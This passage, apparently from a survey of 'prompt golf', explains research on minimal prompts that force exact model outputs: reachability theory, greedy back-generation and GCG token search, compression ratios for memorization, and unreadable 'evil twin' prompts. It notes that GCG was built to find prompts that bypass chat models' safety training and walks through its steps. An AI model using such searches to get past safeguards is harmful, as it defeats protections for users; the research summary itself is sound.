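The theorem also offers little help to golfers, because it requires only that prompts be finite. A jump to an instruction 13 places ahead takes 15 tokens, because the prompt represents the distance as a row of plus signs. The output includes all the working, so it would fail an exact match unless the referee looked only at the answer. Some programs never stop, so the organiser's exhaustive search could get stuck on a prompt that produces tokens for ever.

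### Reachable outputs

For a given trained model, the practical question is which outputs a prompt of limited length can produce. Bhargava and colleagues define this using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft. An output y is reachable from a fixed starting text x₀ if some prompt u makes the model produce y. The player isn't allowed to write y in the model's place. In their main setting the prompt comes before the fixed text, so the reachable output set for prompts of up to k tokens is

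Rᵏ(x₀) = all y such that M(u + x₀) = y for some u with |u| ≤ k.

The length of a minimal prompt for y is the smallest k for which y belongs to this set.

A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody could check this, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version called k-ε controllability. It uses a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text and a desired output. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if

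Pr[y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε

for a pair drawn from it at random. Suppose a dataset has 200 pairs, and prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the desired output in 190 of them. With k = 10, the model is then controllable with ε = 0.05.

The value of ε depends on the dataset as well as the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as prompts of up to nine tokens, so if the desired outputs were random ten-token strings, those prompts would leave ε at 0.99998 or higher for any model. Counting sets no such limit for single-token outputs, because there are as many one-token prompts as targets. The search experiments by Bhargava and colleagues used single-token targets, so their success rates don't apply to whole sentences.

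### A limit inside one attention layer

A counting argument shows that most strings have no short prompt, but not which ones. Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem that can rule out particular targets, though only for one component of a model, the attention layer. This layer takes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and replaces it with a weighted average of new vectors, called values, one computed from each token. The weight on each value depends on how well a "key" computed from its token matches a "query" computed from the token being updated.

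Suppose the layer receives k prompt tokens along with the fixed text, and someone wants it to produce particular vectors at the positions of the fixed text. Without a prompt, the vector at position i will usually point partly in the wrong direction. Let wᵢ be the length of its wrong part, meaning the part at right angles to the desired vector. The theorem states that no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired vectors if, at any position i,

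wᵢ > kγᵢ, where γᵢ = (eᵅ / gᵢ) σ₃Mᵤ and α = σ₁σ₂MᵤMₓ / √d.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- Mᵤ and Mₓ are the greatest lengths of the vectors that enter the layer for the prompt and for the fixed text.
- σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the largest factors by which the layer can stretch a vector when it computes queries, keys and values. Mathematicians call them the largest singular values of the three weight matrices.
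- d is the number of entries in a key.
- eᵅ is therefore the most weight that a single prompt token can attract, before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1.
- gᵢ is the total weight, also before scaling, that position i gives to the fixed text.

The proof compares two contributions to the average. If the prompt receives a total weight P, the wrong part shrinks to gᵢ / (gᵢ + P) of its original length, and the prompt's own contribution has length at most σ₃Mᵤ × P / (gᵢ + P). The prompt can therefore cancel the wrong part only if Pσ₃Mᵤ is at least gᵢwᵢ. Since k tokens can receive a total weight of at most keᵅ, substituting this bound for P gives the condition in the theorem.

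If wᵢ is 3 and γᵢ is 0.5, for example, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work. Six tokens might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because it gives only a sufficient condition for a target to be unreachable. The inequality clearly implies that a larger gᵢ lowers the threshold and so rules out more targets, although the discussion in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite. The lower threshold makes sense because the fixed text takes up more of the attention when gᵢ is larger.

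The condition can also be very loose. The term eᵅ comes from assuming that queries and keys line up as well as possible. Raising α from 1 to 10 makes this term about 8,100 times as large, and the theorem may then rule out hardly anything.

The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns the vectors in one attention layer, while a golfer wants a piece of text. Many different vectors can lead to the same next token, so a prompt may miss one set of vectors and still produce "42". A real model also has many layers, with other operations between them that can change the result. Bhargava and colleagues call extending the theorem to several layers an open problem. For now, nobody can use it to show that a chat model has no five-token prompt for a given sentence.

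### Why the best prompt can look wrong

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best prompt may not resemble the task, even in a very simple setting, although players tend to look for prompts that do. The researchers replaced text with sequences of ones and zeros, like the results of coin flips. A prompt was a short sequence of flips, and the best prompt was the one that led to the most accurate predictions of the flips that followed. There are only 65,534 possible prompts of up to 15 flips, so the researchers tested every one, both on an ideal predictor, which makes the best possible use of its training data, and on more than 1,000 small neural networks.

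In one experiment, half of the training sequences came from a coin that gives a one 20% of the time and half from a coin that gives a one 70% of the time. The task was to find a prompt that made the model predict flips as if they came from the 70% coin. For the ideal predictor, the best prompt was always a row of ones, rather than the more obvious choice of a typical sample from that coin, with seven ones in ten flips.

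The model only has to identify which of the two coins produced the flips. Each 1 in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Adding 0s makes the prompt look more like the task, but it also makes the other coin more plausible. After an unnatural prompt of five 1s, the ideal predictor gives a 69.9% chance of another 1. After a more natural prompt twice as long, with seven 1s in ten flips, it gives 69.85%, which is slightly further from 70%.

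The best prompt therefore depends on the training data as well as the task. When Wenliang and colleagues trained on flips of coins with every possible bias, the best prompts did contain about 70% ones, if the prompt and the sequence to predict were long enough. A golfer doesn't know what data a commercial model was trained on, and so can't easily predict which odd prompts will work or explain why.

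Natural-looking prompts can also be much longer than necessary. In a task where the coin's bias switched back and forth, typical samples had to be three to eight times as long as the best 15-flip prompt to work equally well. In another task, where the model chose repeatedly between two slot machines, the best prompt was a quarter as long as expert demonstrations that earned the same reward.

### Are short prompts really better?

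Several studies, including that of Bhargava and colleagues, have reported that short prompts can work surprisingly well compared with longer ones. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that some of this advantage may arise because researchers search too few of the possible long prompts. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the vocabulary size, so a fixed search budget covers a rapidly shrinking share of them.

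Their coin example shows how this could mislead a researcher. With the same 20% and 70% coins in training, suppose the task is to predict one flip of a 60% coin. If the prompt can have up to nine flips, the best prompt has only three, two ones and a zero. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that short prompts are best. When the limit rises to ten, the best prompt jumps to ten flips, five of each. The best length can never fall as the limit rises, because the previous best prompt is still available and only a longer one can replace it. The longer prompt improves the ideal predictor's estimate only slightly, from 61.1% to 59.8%, and the next-best prompts are often so close that a researcher with a modest amount of test data can pick the wrong one.

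Wenliang and colleagues also tested language models on film reviews. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write prompts of different lengths, then measured how well each prompt helped the smaller models GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predict positive or negative reviews. The best prompts averaged around three words and included "Perfect." and "Hooey." On GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best for both kinds of review. Finding the best prompt even half the time took between 1,000 and 2,000 reviews, whereas researchers who optimize prompts typically use about 200.

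This result doesn't settle the argument about length. The prompts came from a list, and the long ones, of about 20 words, were a tiny sample of what was possible. Another explanation the researchers offer is that a longer prompt adds details that don't suit every review. For example, praise for the animation doesn't help predict a review of a film without any. They note that if the task were to reproduce one particular review, the best prompt might be the review itself followed by "Now I repeat my review verbatim:". That prompt would be very long and would again rely on quotation.

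Too little searching would affect claims about which length works best, but not evidence that a particular short prompt works. If "XLII" produces 42 reliably, longer prompts that nobody has tried can't change its score. The coin experiments also leave out the further training that teaches chat models to follow instructions. As Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge, a person can ask a chat model for a sequence with 70% ones, and their theory doesn't cover such prompts.

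## Machine search for the shortest prompt

A program can't test every short prompt on a real model, so it needs a good way to choose which ones to try. When "six times seven" fails, a human player sees only the wrong reply, but a program with full access to the model can measure how probable "42" was and whether the next attempt makes it more probable. The main methods therefore need a model whose weights are public.

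### How the searches work

Bhargava and colleagues used one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for longer prompts. Both start with a fixed text and a target token, then search for a prompt that, placed before the fixed text, makes the target the model's most probable next token.

Greedy back-generation, a method devised for the shortest prompts, builds the prompt from its last token to its first. Suppose the fixed text is "The answer is" and the target is "42". The program tries every token in the vocabulary in front of the text and keeps the one that makes "42" most probable. If that token is "Hitchhiker", the program next tries every token in front of "Hitchhiker The answer is" and again keeps the best one. The method is greedy because it never changes a token it has kept.

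Adding each token requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary. Falcon, one of the models, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens according to the paper, so building a three-token prompt takes about 197,000 runs. Trying every three-token prompt would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴. For a model with 7 billion parameters, adding each token took one to four minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

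Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) worked better for prompts of four tokens or more. It starts with a complete prompt and improves it by swapping tokens. Other researchers had developed it to find prompts that get past chat models' safety training.

1. The program fills the prompt with random tokens.
2. It calculates how a small change at each position would affect the target's probability.
3. From this it lists the 128 most promising replacement tokens for each position.
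4. It makes 768 new versions of the prompt, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's list.
5. It runs the model on all 768, keeps the version that makes the target most probable, and goes back to step 2.

Bhargava and colleagues repeated this 34 times for each prompt. Step 2 works with the tokens' vectors. If e is the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient at that position, the swap should change the loss by about

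(e′ − e) · g,

where the loss is −log P(target), so a lower loss means a more probable target. A single calculation gives g for every position, and the program can then rank the whole vocabulary without running the model on each token. The ranking is rough, because a gradient describes small changes and a swap can be a large one. That is why step 5 tests the candidates properly.

A back-off loop combines the two methods. It tries back-generation for prompts of one, two and three tokens, then GCG for four, six, eight and ten, and stops at the first length that works. Because the loop skips five, seven and nine, a target recorded at six tokens may need only five.

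### Why a failed search proves little

A successful search proves that a working prompt exists, because anyone can run the prompt and get the target output. If the loop stops after ten tokens without finding one, a working prompt may still exist. GCG tests about 26,000 prompts in 34 rounds. Falcon has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible prompts of just four tokens, so the search covers roughly one in 700 trillion of them.

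A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck. Suppose the target output is "42", the current prompt is "old times ago" and the solution is "six times seven". Changing only "old" to "six" may not make "42" more probable, and neither may changing only "ago" to "seven". The search then has no basis for making either change, although making both would reach the solution.

Even the one-token search can miss a solution. In the published pseudocode, back-generation keeps the token that gives the target the highest probability, and the loop then checks only that token. For example, one token might raise "42" to 30% but also raise "yes" to 40%, while another raises "42" to only 20% and leaves every other reply below 10%. The second token would produce "42" under greedy decoding, but the program would keep the first and record a failure.

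The share of targets that a search reaches is therefore a lower bound on the share that prompts of that length can reach. In k-ε controllability terms, the share of failures is an upper bound on ε for the cases tested. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the prompts that such searches find as a lower bound on the reachable set.

### Results for one-token targets

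Bhargava and colleagues took fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One set of targets was the tokens that came next in the articles. Another was the 75 tokens that the model rated most probable after each text. For the hardest set, they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the most probable token to the least. The table shows how many targets the search reached with at most ten prompt tokens.

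| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.16% of 5,000 | 98.64% of 5,000 | 97.00% of 500 |
| One of the 75 likeliest tokens | 89.39% of 1,875 | 85.49% of 1,875 | 85.71% of 750 |
| Drawn evenly by rank | 46.42% of 616 | Not tested | Not tested |

The true next token is an easy target because a model trained to continue text already gives many of these tokens a high probability. The 75 most likely tokens are a better test, but they came from only 25 fixed texts for the two smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b. A few texts that were unusually hard to steer could have shifted those percentages a lot.

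Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, a target's rank had little to do with how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable with four prompt tokens or fewer. The target's starting probability was also a poor guide to prompt length, although targets that were already very probable never needed the longest prompts. A golfer therefore can't assume that a very unlikely output needs a long prompt.

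The search found no working prompt for more than half of the evenly drawn targets. Many of these were probably word fragments and odd symbols that rarely follow ordinary English. For any given one, the experiment can't show whether no ten-token prompt exists or the search missed it.

Longer prompts reached more targets. In the test with true next tokens, each added prompt token cut the share of failures by roughly the same proportion. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

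These results apply only loosely to prompt golf, because the experiment didn't check what the model wrote after the target token. A prompt that made the model continue "The answer is" with "42" would have counted even if the next words were "nd Street". The models were also base models from 2023, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer models, which may be easier or harder to steer with a few odd tokens.

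### From one token to whole passages

Schwarzschild and colleagues applied GCG to whole passages. Their measure, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR), is

ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the passage and |x*| the number in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding. If the shortest prompt for a 24-token quotation has eight tokens, the ratio is 24 / 8 = 3. In their main experiments, they counted a passage as memorized if the ratio was above 1.

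For a passage, the loss has to cover every token, so the program adds up

−log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

over all positions i. This measures how well the prompt x would lead the model through the passage if every earlier token were already right. The search succeeds only when the model produces the whole passage on its own.

The MiniPrompt algorithm looks for the shortest prompt length at which GCG succeeds. It starts with five random tokens and gives GCG up to 200 steps. After a success, it starts again with one token fewer. After a failure, it adds five tokens and raises the step limit by 20%.

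1. GCG fails with 5 tokens, so MiniPrompt moves up to 10.
2. GCG succeeds with 10, then with 9, then with 8.
3. GCG fails with 7. The next length would be 12, but MiniPrompt already has an eight-token prompt, so it stops.

The resulting ratio is 3. MiniPrompt never tries six tokens in this case, and its failure at seven may have been due to an unlucky random start. If a six-token prompt exists, the true ratio is at least 4. The algorithm can overestimate the length of the shortest prompt but not underestimate it, so its ratios are lower bounds. A search took a few minutes when a very short prompt existed and around ten hours in the worst case.

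### Which passages have short prompts

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran most of their tests on Pythia, a family of small base models whose training text is public. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 100 famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% had a ratio above 1. ChatGPT's paraphrases of the same quotations averaged 0.68, and only 11% had a ratio above 1. The ideas in both versions were presumably in the training text, so the difference suggests that the short prompts depended on the exact wording.

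Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training text had an average ratio between those of the quotations and recent news. The search found shorter prompts for some of these sentences, typically stock ones such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." It found no shorter prompt for any Associated Press sentence from November 2023, after the models' training, or for any of 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens. The result for random strings fits the counting argument.

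The average ratio for famous quotations and the share of quotations with a ratio above 1 both rose with model size across Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. A larger model can store more text for a short prompt to retrieve.

An average ratio of 1.17 is modest, since a 14-token quotation would still need a prompt of about 12 tokens. At the ratio for paraphrases, a 14-token text needs a prompt of about 21 tokens, which is longer than a short instruction to repeat the text followed by the text itself. A small base model may not follow such an instruction, but the figure also suggests that a search starting from random tokens can miss a simple solution.

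The ratios were much higher on Llama-2-7B-chat. For five famous quotations they averaged 6.54 or 4.74, depending on whether a system prompt forbade famous quotations. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the program left a request such as "Give me a famous quote." in place and counted only the tokens it added. In one case it added two tokens to get a quotation of roughly 25, for a ratio of about 12. In prompt golf, the request's six or so tokens would also count, lowering the ratio to about 3.

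GCG could in theory favour some kinds of text because their gradients are more informative. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this by replacing GCG with random search, which picks replacement tokens without using gradients. Random search found slightly longer prompts, but the pattern across the four kinds of text was the same.

### Compression without memory

A chat model can turn "count from 1 to 1000" into thousands of characters. If each number and each comma is one token, the output has about 2,000 tokens, so an eight-token prompt gives an output-to-prompt ratio of 250, far above that of any famous quotation. The model need not have memorized the list, since it can work out each number from the one before. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention this prompt in a footnote but leave such cases aside because they are interested in creative works. Outputs like this are some of the best targets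 for prompt golf, where a computed output counts as much as a recalled one.

The number of passages counted as memorized also depends on the threshold. A general compression program for short English texts can shorten many sentences without having memorized any. When the researchers required the model to compress a passage more than such a program does, many fewer passages counted as memorized.

They also found that models trained to forget certain texts could often still reproduce them from short prompts. Other papers, including *Obliviate* (2025), have used the ratio for similar tests, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes it as a prominent measure of memorization. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) point out in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorization still has no generally accepted definition.

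The strongest criticism comes from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). It used the same procedure to search for prompts that make Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search succeeded, but it also succeeded for a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The model can't have memorized Brunson's statement, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show memorization.

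The prompt for Brunson's statement reused some of the statement's own tokens. Cooper and colleagues suggest charging for this by changing the ratio to

|y| / (|x*| + λo),

where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the charge for each. If a ten-token prompt for a 12-token statement reuses four of its tokens, a charge of 1 lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 12 / 14, or about 0.86. They note that a charge could push Brunson's ratio below 1 without affecting Gretzky's, though they haven't tested the idea as a measure. A very large λ would amount to prompt golf's ban on the target's words.

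Their main remedy is to run the same search on comparable texts that the model can't have seen, and to claim memorization only for a text that scores higher than nearly all of those. With N comparison texts, they calculate

p = (1 + the number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If a quotation has a higher ratio than all of 99 recent statements of similar length, p is 1 in 100. The comparison also accounts for prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. In one test, the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 other passages at equal rates, so the comparison gave no sign of memorization.

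The prompts still count in golf despite this criticism, because a golfer doesn't need to know whether a model recalled the target. The Brunson result is even encouraging for players, since it shows that an unseen sentence can have a prompt shorter than itself. The tests with news sentences on Pythia had produced no such prompt. But the result covers only one sentence, and a ban on the target's words would have ruled out its prompt.

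### Prompts made of numbers instead of words

A text prompt can use only the vectors in the model's vocabulary, one for each token, but a program with access to the model can feed in any vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a model could produce from one such vector. For each text, they left the model unchanged and adjusted the vector step by step until the model's predictions matched the text.

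Llama-3.1-8B reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, Llama-3.2-1B up to 512, and Pythia-160M up to 80. On the Llama models, the maximum length was the same for stories published after the models' training as for old books that were probably in the training data, so the method doesn't depend on memorized text. Llama-3.1-8B also reproduced up to 792 tokens of random words.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens each time. A text of 1,568 tokens could pass with 15 mistakes. Prompt golf requires an exact match, so a single mistake would fail it. When the model writes the reply freely, an early mistake could also change what follows.

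The result seems to contradict the limit on short prompts, but a vector holds far more information than a token. If it has d numbers of b bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, it can specify at most

d × b / log₂ V

tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B a vector has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from the model's vocabulary of 128,256. Choosing one ordinary token takes only about 17 bits. The 512 tokens that the model produced contain at most about 8,700 bits, so the vector took up nearly four times as much storage as the text.

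The maximum length depends on how hard the text is to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector removed about 4,500 to 4,900 bits of uncertainty on average, whatever the kind of text. A vector that can remove 4,800 bits is enough for 1,600 tokens if each adds three bits of uncertainty, but for only 800 if each adds six. This is why a vector can reproduce a longer passage from a story than of random words. The maximum length grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens on Llama-3.2-1B.

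Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made models produce every token at once instead of one after another. The input was one learned vector followed by enough copies of a second to match the length of the target. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of ordinary text this way, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. When the input was copies of a single vector, Llama-3.2-1B got fewer than half of the tokens right on average, even for texts of two tokens.

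This input wouldn't count as short under golf scoring. It contains only two different vectors, but it takes up as many positions as the target, so its compression ratio is 1. The experiment also shows how much a search can depend on its random start. When 256 texts shared the second vector, accuracy averaged 83% over ten starts, but taking the best start for each text raised the average to almost 100%. Someone who ran the search only once could easily have concluded that sharing the vector doesn't work.

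Players can't type such vectors into a chat window, but the vectors show that the model can produce almost any text of moderate length, with its weights unchanged, if the input carries enough information. Prompt golf is difficult because each word carries so little information.

### Models that write short prompts

The searches above start afresh for every target. A developer could instead train a second model to write prompts, rewarding it when the prompts work and charging it for their length. For prompt golf, the reward might be

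R(x) = success rate of x − λ|x|,

where λ sets the price of each character or token. There seems to be no published model with this reward for exact outputs, but a few projects come close.

*Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an early version of this search. A model edits an existing prompt and is rewarded for making it shorter while keeping the reply similar to the one the original prompt produced. Prompt golf is stricter because it requires the same reply.

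In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) compared a trained compressor of this kind with two methods that need no training. They used 60 long, open-ended prompts written by chat models, averaging 128 words. One untrained method repeatedly asked a model to shorten the prompt. The other kept a pool of the best short versions and asked the model to shorten those further.

The trained compressor shortened prompts the least. With Llama 3.1 8B, its prompts averaged 22% of the original length, compared with 8% for repeated shortening and 4% for the pool. At those rates, a 128-word prompt would shrink to about 28, 10 and 5 words. The three methods were closer with the larger Qwen2.5 32B, at 25%, 17% and 19%.

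The replies to the shortened prompts all had similarity scores between 0.88 and 0.90 out of 1. Five words are unlikely to preserve as much of a 128-word request as 28 do, so the score may not reflect real differences. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss nuances. Scoring two separate replies to the same original prompt against each other would help by giving a baseline for interpreting 0.89.

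Their formula also favours extreme shortening. Length and similarity have equal weight, and an unchanged prompt scores 0.5, which fits

½ × (share of the original length) + ½ × (1 − similarity),

where lower is better. By that formula, the trained compressor's average results with Llama give a score of about 0.165. A one-word prompt whose reply had a similarity of only 0.80 would score about 0.105 and beat it. Exact match would prevent this, because a reply that is merely similar would earn nothing.

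The length penalty can also be too weak to matter. In the hackathon project *PromptOps Arena*, Dar3devil (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write instructions for a smaller one. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, the right format added 0.1, and a prompt longer than 800 characters lost up to 0.1. Prompts of 15 and 799 characters therefore received no penalty. The trained writer's prompts solved 10 of 12 test tasks in two attempts each, and the untrained writer's solved 11 in three. This is far too little data to judge the effect of the training, let alone that of the length penalty.

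Other trained prompt writers ignore length altogether. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, reward a model only for how often its system prompts lead to correct answers. Their analysis still matters for anyone who wants to train a golfer, because it shows when such a reward gives a useful signal. If a prompt has a true success rate p and the trainer tests it with M replies, the variance of the measured rate is

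p(1 − p) / M.

If a prompt works 90% of the time, an estimate of its success rate from 16 replies has a typical error of about 7.5 percentage points. The trainer could easily rank that prompt above one that works 95% of the time, and a length penalty would then favor the less reliable prompt whenever it was shorter.

Gao and colleagues found that training worked on a test of precise output constraints, where different prompts gave clearly different success rates. It failed on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where chance differences between replies obscured the differences between prompts, though training on one problem at a time could still work. Prompt golf has a single target per hole and strict rules about the output, so it should be closer to the cases where training works, if the trainer runs each prompt enough times.

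## What minimal prompts look like and whether they work on other models

Deleting words from a working prompt until no more can be removed without breaking it usually leaves text that reads like a telegram. A search such as GCG, which swaps tokens without regard to grammar, usually produces gibberish, some of which also works on models that weren't used in the search.

### Cutting down a prompt that works

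*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* applies delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. The method removes large pieces first, then smaller ones.

1. The program splits the prompt into two pieces and tests each one alone. If a piece works by itself, the program keeps it and starts again.
2. If neither piece works, the program tests the prompt with each piece missing and drops a piece if the rest still works.
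3. If it can't drop anything, it splits the prompt into twice as many pieces and repeats the tests.
4. It stops when the pieces can't get any smaller and removing any one of them makes the prompt fail.

The researchers used this on a worked example of 1,749 characters, which showed a model how to turn requests for Python functions into logic. The example broke each request into constraints, such as "returns a new list", and labelled them C1, C2 and so on. It then gave an expression like P1 → (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3), meaning request P1 requires all three constraints. Notes at the end explained how one request differed from the previous one.

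A shortened example counted as working if the model produced the same logical expressions with it as with the full example. The expressions had to match on two test cases of two requests each, and again when the program repeated the test. This is more lenient than requiring an exact match, because text outside the expressions can differ.

The program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, tested at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. The smallest cut was 38.4%, on Mistral-Small-24B, and the largest was 87.3%, on Llama-3.3-70B. The program could generally remove more of the example on larger models, about 4.3 percentage points more for each extra 10 billion parameters. But six models are too few to establish that trend firmly, and two of nearly the same size, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 68% and 52%.

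The researchers conclude that models need the labels and logical expressions but can do without the prose. Their figures support a weaker version of this claim. The program removed 73% of the notes comparing requests, but also 51% of the logical expressions and 43% to 54% of the labels. It removed 46% of the constraints, which are short English phrases, about the same share as for the labels. The models seem to have needed a pattern to copy more than an explanation of it.

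Passing the test twice didn't guarantee that a prompt was reliable. In ten further runs at temperature 0, only four of the six models always matched the results of the full example. Qwen-2.5-72B omitted one constraint from each expression in one test case.

### When no single word can go

A prompt may be much longer than necessary even if no single word can be removed from it. Suppose the target is exactly "42" and a model produces it from the eight-word prompt "what is six times seven reply digits only". Delta debugging might go as follows.

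1. Neither half of the prompt works alone.
2. The program splits the prompt into pairs of words. It still works without "what is", so six words remain.
3. Without "digits only", the model replies "Six times seven is 42.", which fails. Dropping either of the other pairs removes one of the numbers.
4. The program moves on to single words and finds that it can drop "reply". This leaves "six times seven digits only".
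5. Without "only", the model explains that the digits are 4 and 2. Without "digits", it replies "Only 42." Removing any other word spoils the sum, so the program stops at five words.

Suppose this model answers "six times seven" with just 42. The program never tests that prompt, because it would have to remove "digits" and "only" together, and removing either one alone fails. The five-word prompt is therefore a local minimum. It would score 37 points in the web game, while the three-word prompt would score 25. "XLII" would score 14 if it also works, but no series of deletions from the original eight words can produce it.

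There are only 255 ways to delete words from an eight-word prompt, so a program could test them all. For a 40-word prompt, there are about 1.1 trillion.

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) showed in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* that real prompts have local minima too. They deleted tokens from prompts that contained a worked example of a classification task and judged each version by its accuracy. Deleting tokens in different random orders led to different final prompts, some much more accurate than others.

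Their results also show that the number of tokens removed depends heavily on the search method. A method that always took the best single deletion got stuck after removing 8.7% of the tokens on average. Another, which went through the prompt from left to right and tolerated small losses of accuracy, removed 60.2% and ended up almost as accurate. The best method kept a pool of prompts and deleted up to four tokens at a time, raising average accuracy on six tasks from 69.6% to 77.5%. A golfer would get stuck later than someone seeking accuracy, because a golfer can accept any deletion that leaves the output unchanged.

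Some deletions even improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues cut "this", "to be", "have" and "the" from a popular instruction for arithmetic problems, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 81.5% to 86.7%.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough measure of how far deletion can fall short of finding the shortest prompt. The researchers had the base model Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages that averaged 39 tokens, then deleted tokens from each passage one at a time, keeping the continuation exactly the same. This removed 61% of the tokens and left about 15. GCG found ten-token prompts for the same continuations, and deletion cut these to about eight, so deletion from the original text had stopped at nearly twice the length of a prompt that worked. The gap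 may be smaller for other passages, because the researchers kept only those for which GCG found a ten-token prompt. The continuations averaged only 8.4 tokens, so even the shortest prompts were about as long as their outputs.

### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that could replace readable ones. For each original prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process.", they collected 100 replies from the chat model Vicuna-7B. They then used GCG to find a prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. To compare the two prompts they used the divergence

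d = average of [log P(reply | original) − log P(reply | replacement)],

taken over replies to the original. It is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

They also showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. For the star example, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3, while the search found a jumble ending in "of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4. Over 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

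These "evil twins" can be long, and they only have to produce replies similar to those of the original prompt. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply to the original is about 80 times less probable when the model is given the twin instead. The difference per token is small in a long reply, but prompt golf requires one exact output. The ten-token prompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues are closer to prompt golf because each had to reproduce a continuation word for word under greedy decoding.

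In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings from which a model could reconstruct a given sentence. They shuffled the sentence's words, inserted exclamation marks and then swapped tokens one at a time. At each step they kept the version that made the original sentence most probable for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B combined. In one case, a sentence about starfish became a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7" and scraps of code. This shows how strange a usable prompt can be, but the string was far longer than the sentence, so the method doesn't show how short a prompt can be.

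### Which tokens matter

The last token usually matters most. In one example from Rakotonirina and colleagues, the original passage named a film critic and ended with "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The machine-made prompt was mostly nonsense but ended with the same mark. Both led the model to write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Across their prompts, the last token and the first token of the continuation formed pairs about as common as those in ordinary text, but most neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred together in the training data.

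About a fifth of the tokens in these prompts could be deleted without changing the output. Others were fillers, which were needed but could be swapped for many unrelated tokens. The rest were keywords, which had fewer working substitutes and usually carried some meaning. Replacing "Tehran" with "Iran" in one prompt left the continuation unchanged, while replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in another changed "the largest city in Arizona" to the largest in Canada.

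Melamed and colleagues had found few tokens that could be ignored. When they replaced a token with a marker for an unknown word, replies to the twins usually changed more than replies to readable prompts did. The two results are compatible because Rakotonirina's team tried 10,000 replacements in each position. Half of the tokens had at most 15 replacements that worked, so a single fixed replacement would usually fail.

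Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made twins for 17 open models and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. In the base models, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark. Removing the full stop from one jumble of about 20 words changed the replies roughly six times as much as removing "Bee", the next most influential token. Readable prompts also depended heavily on punctuation and nouns, but the twins used words rarer in the training data.

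In the strings made by Duan and colleagues, the most influential tokens tended to be words from the original sentence. When the researchers barred the search from using those words, the strings worked much less well.

### How well the prompts transfer

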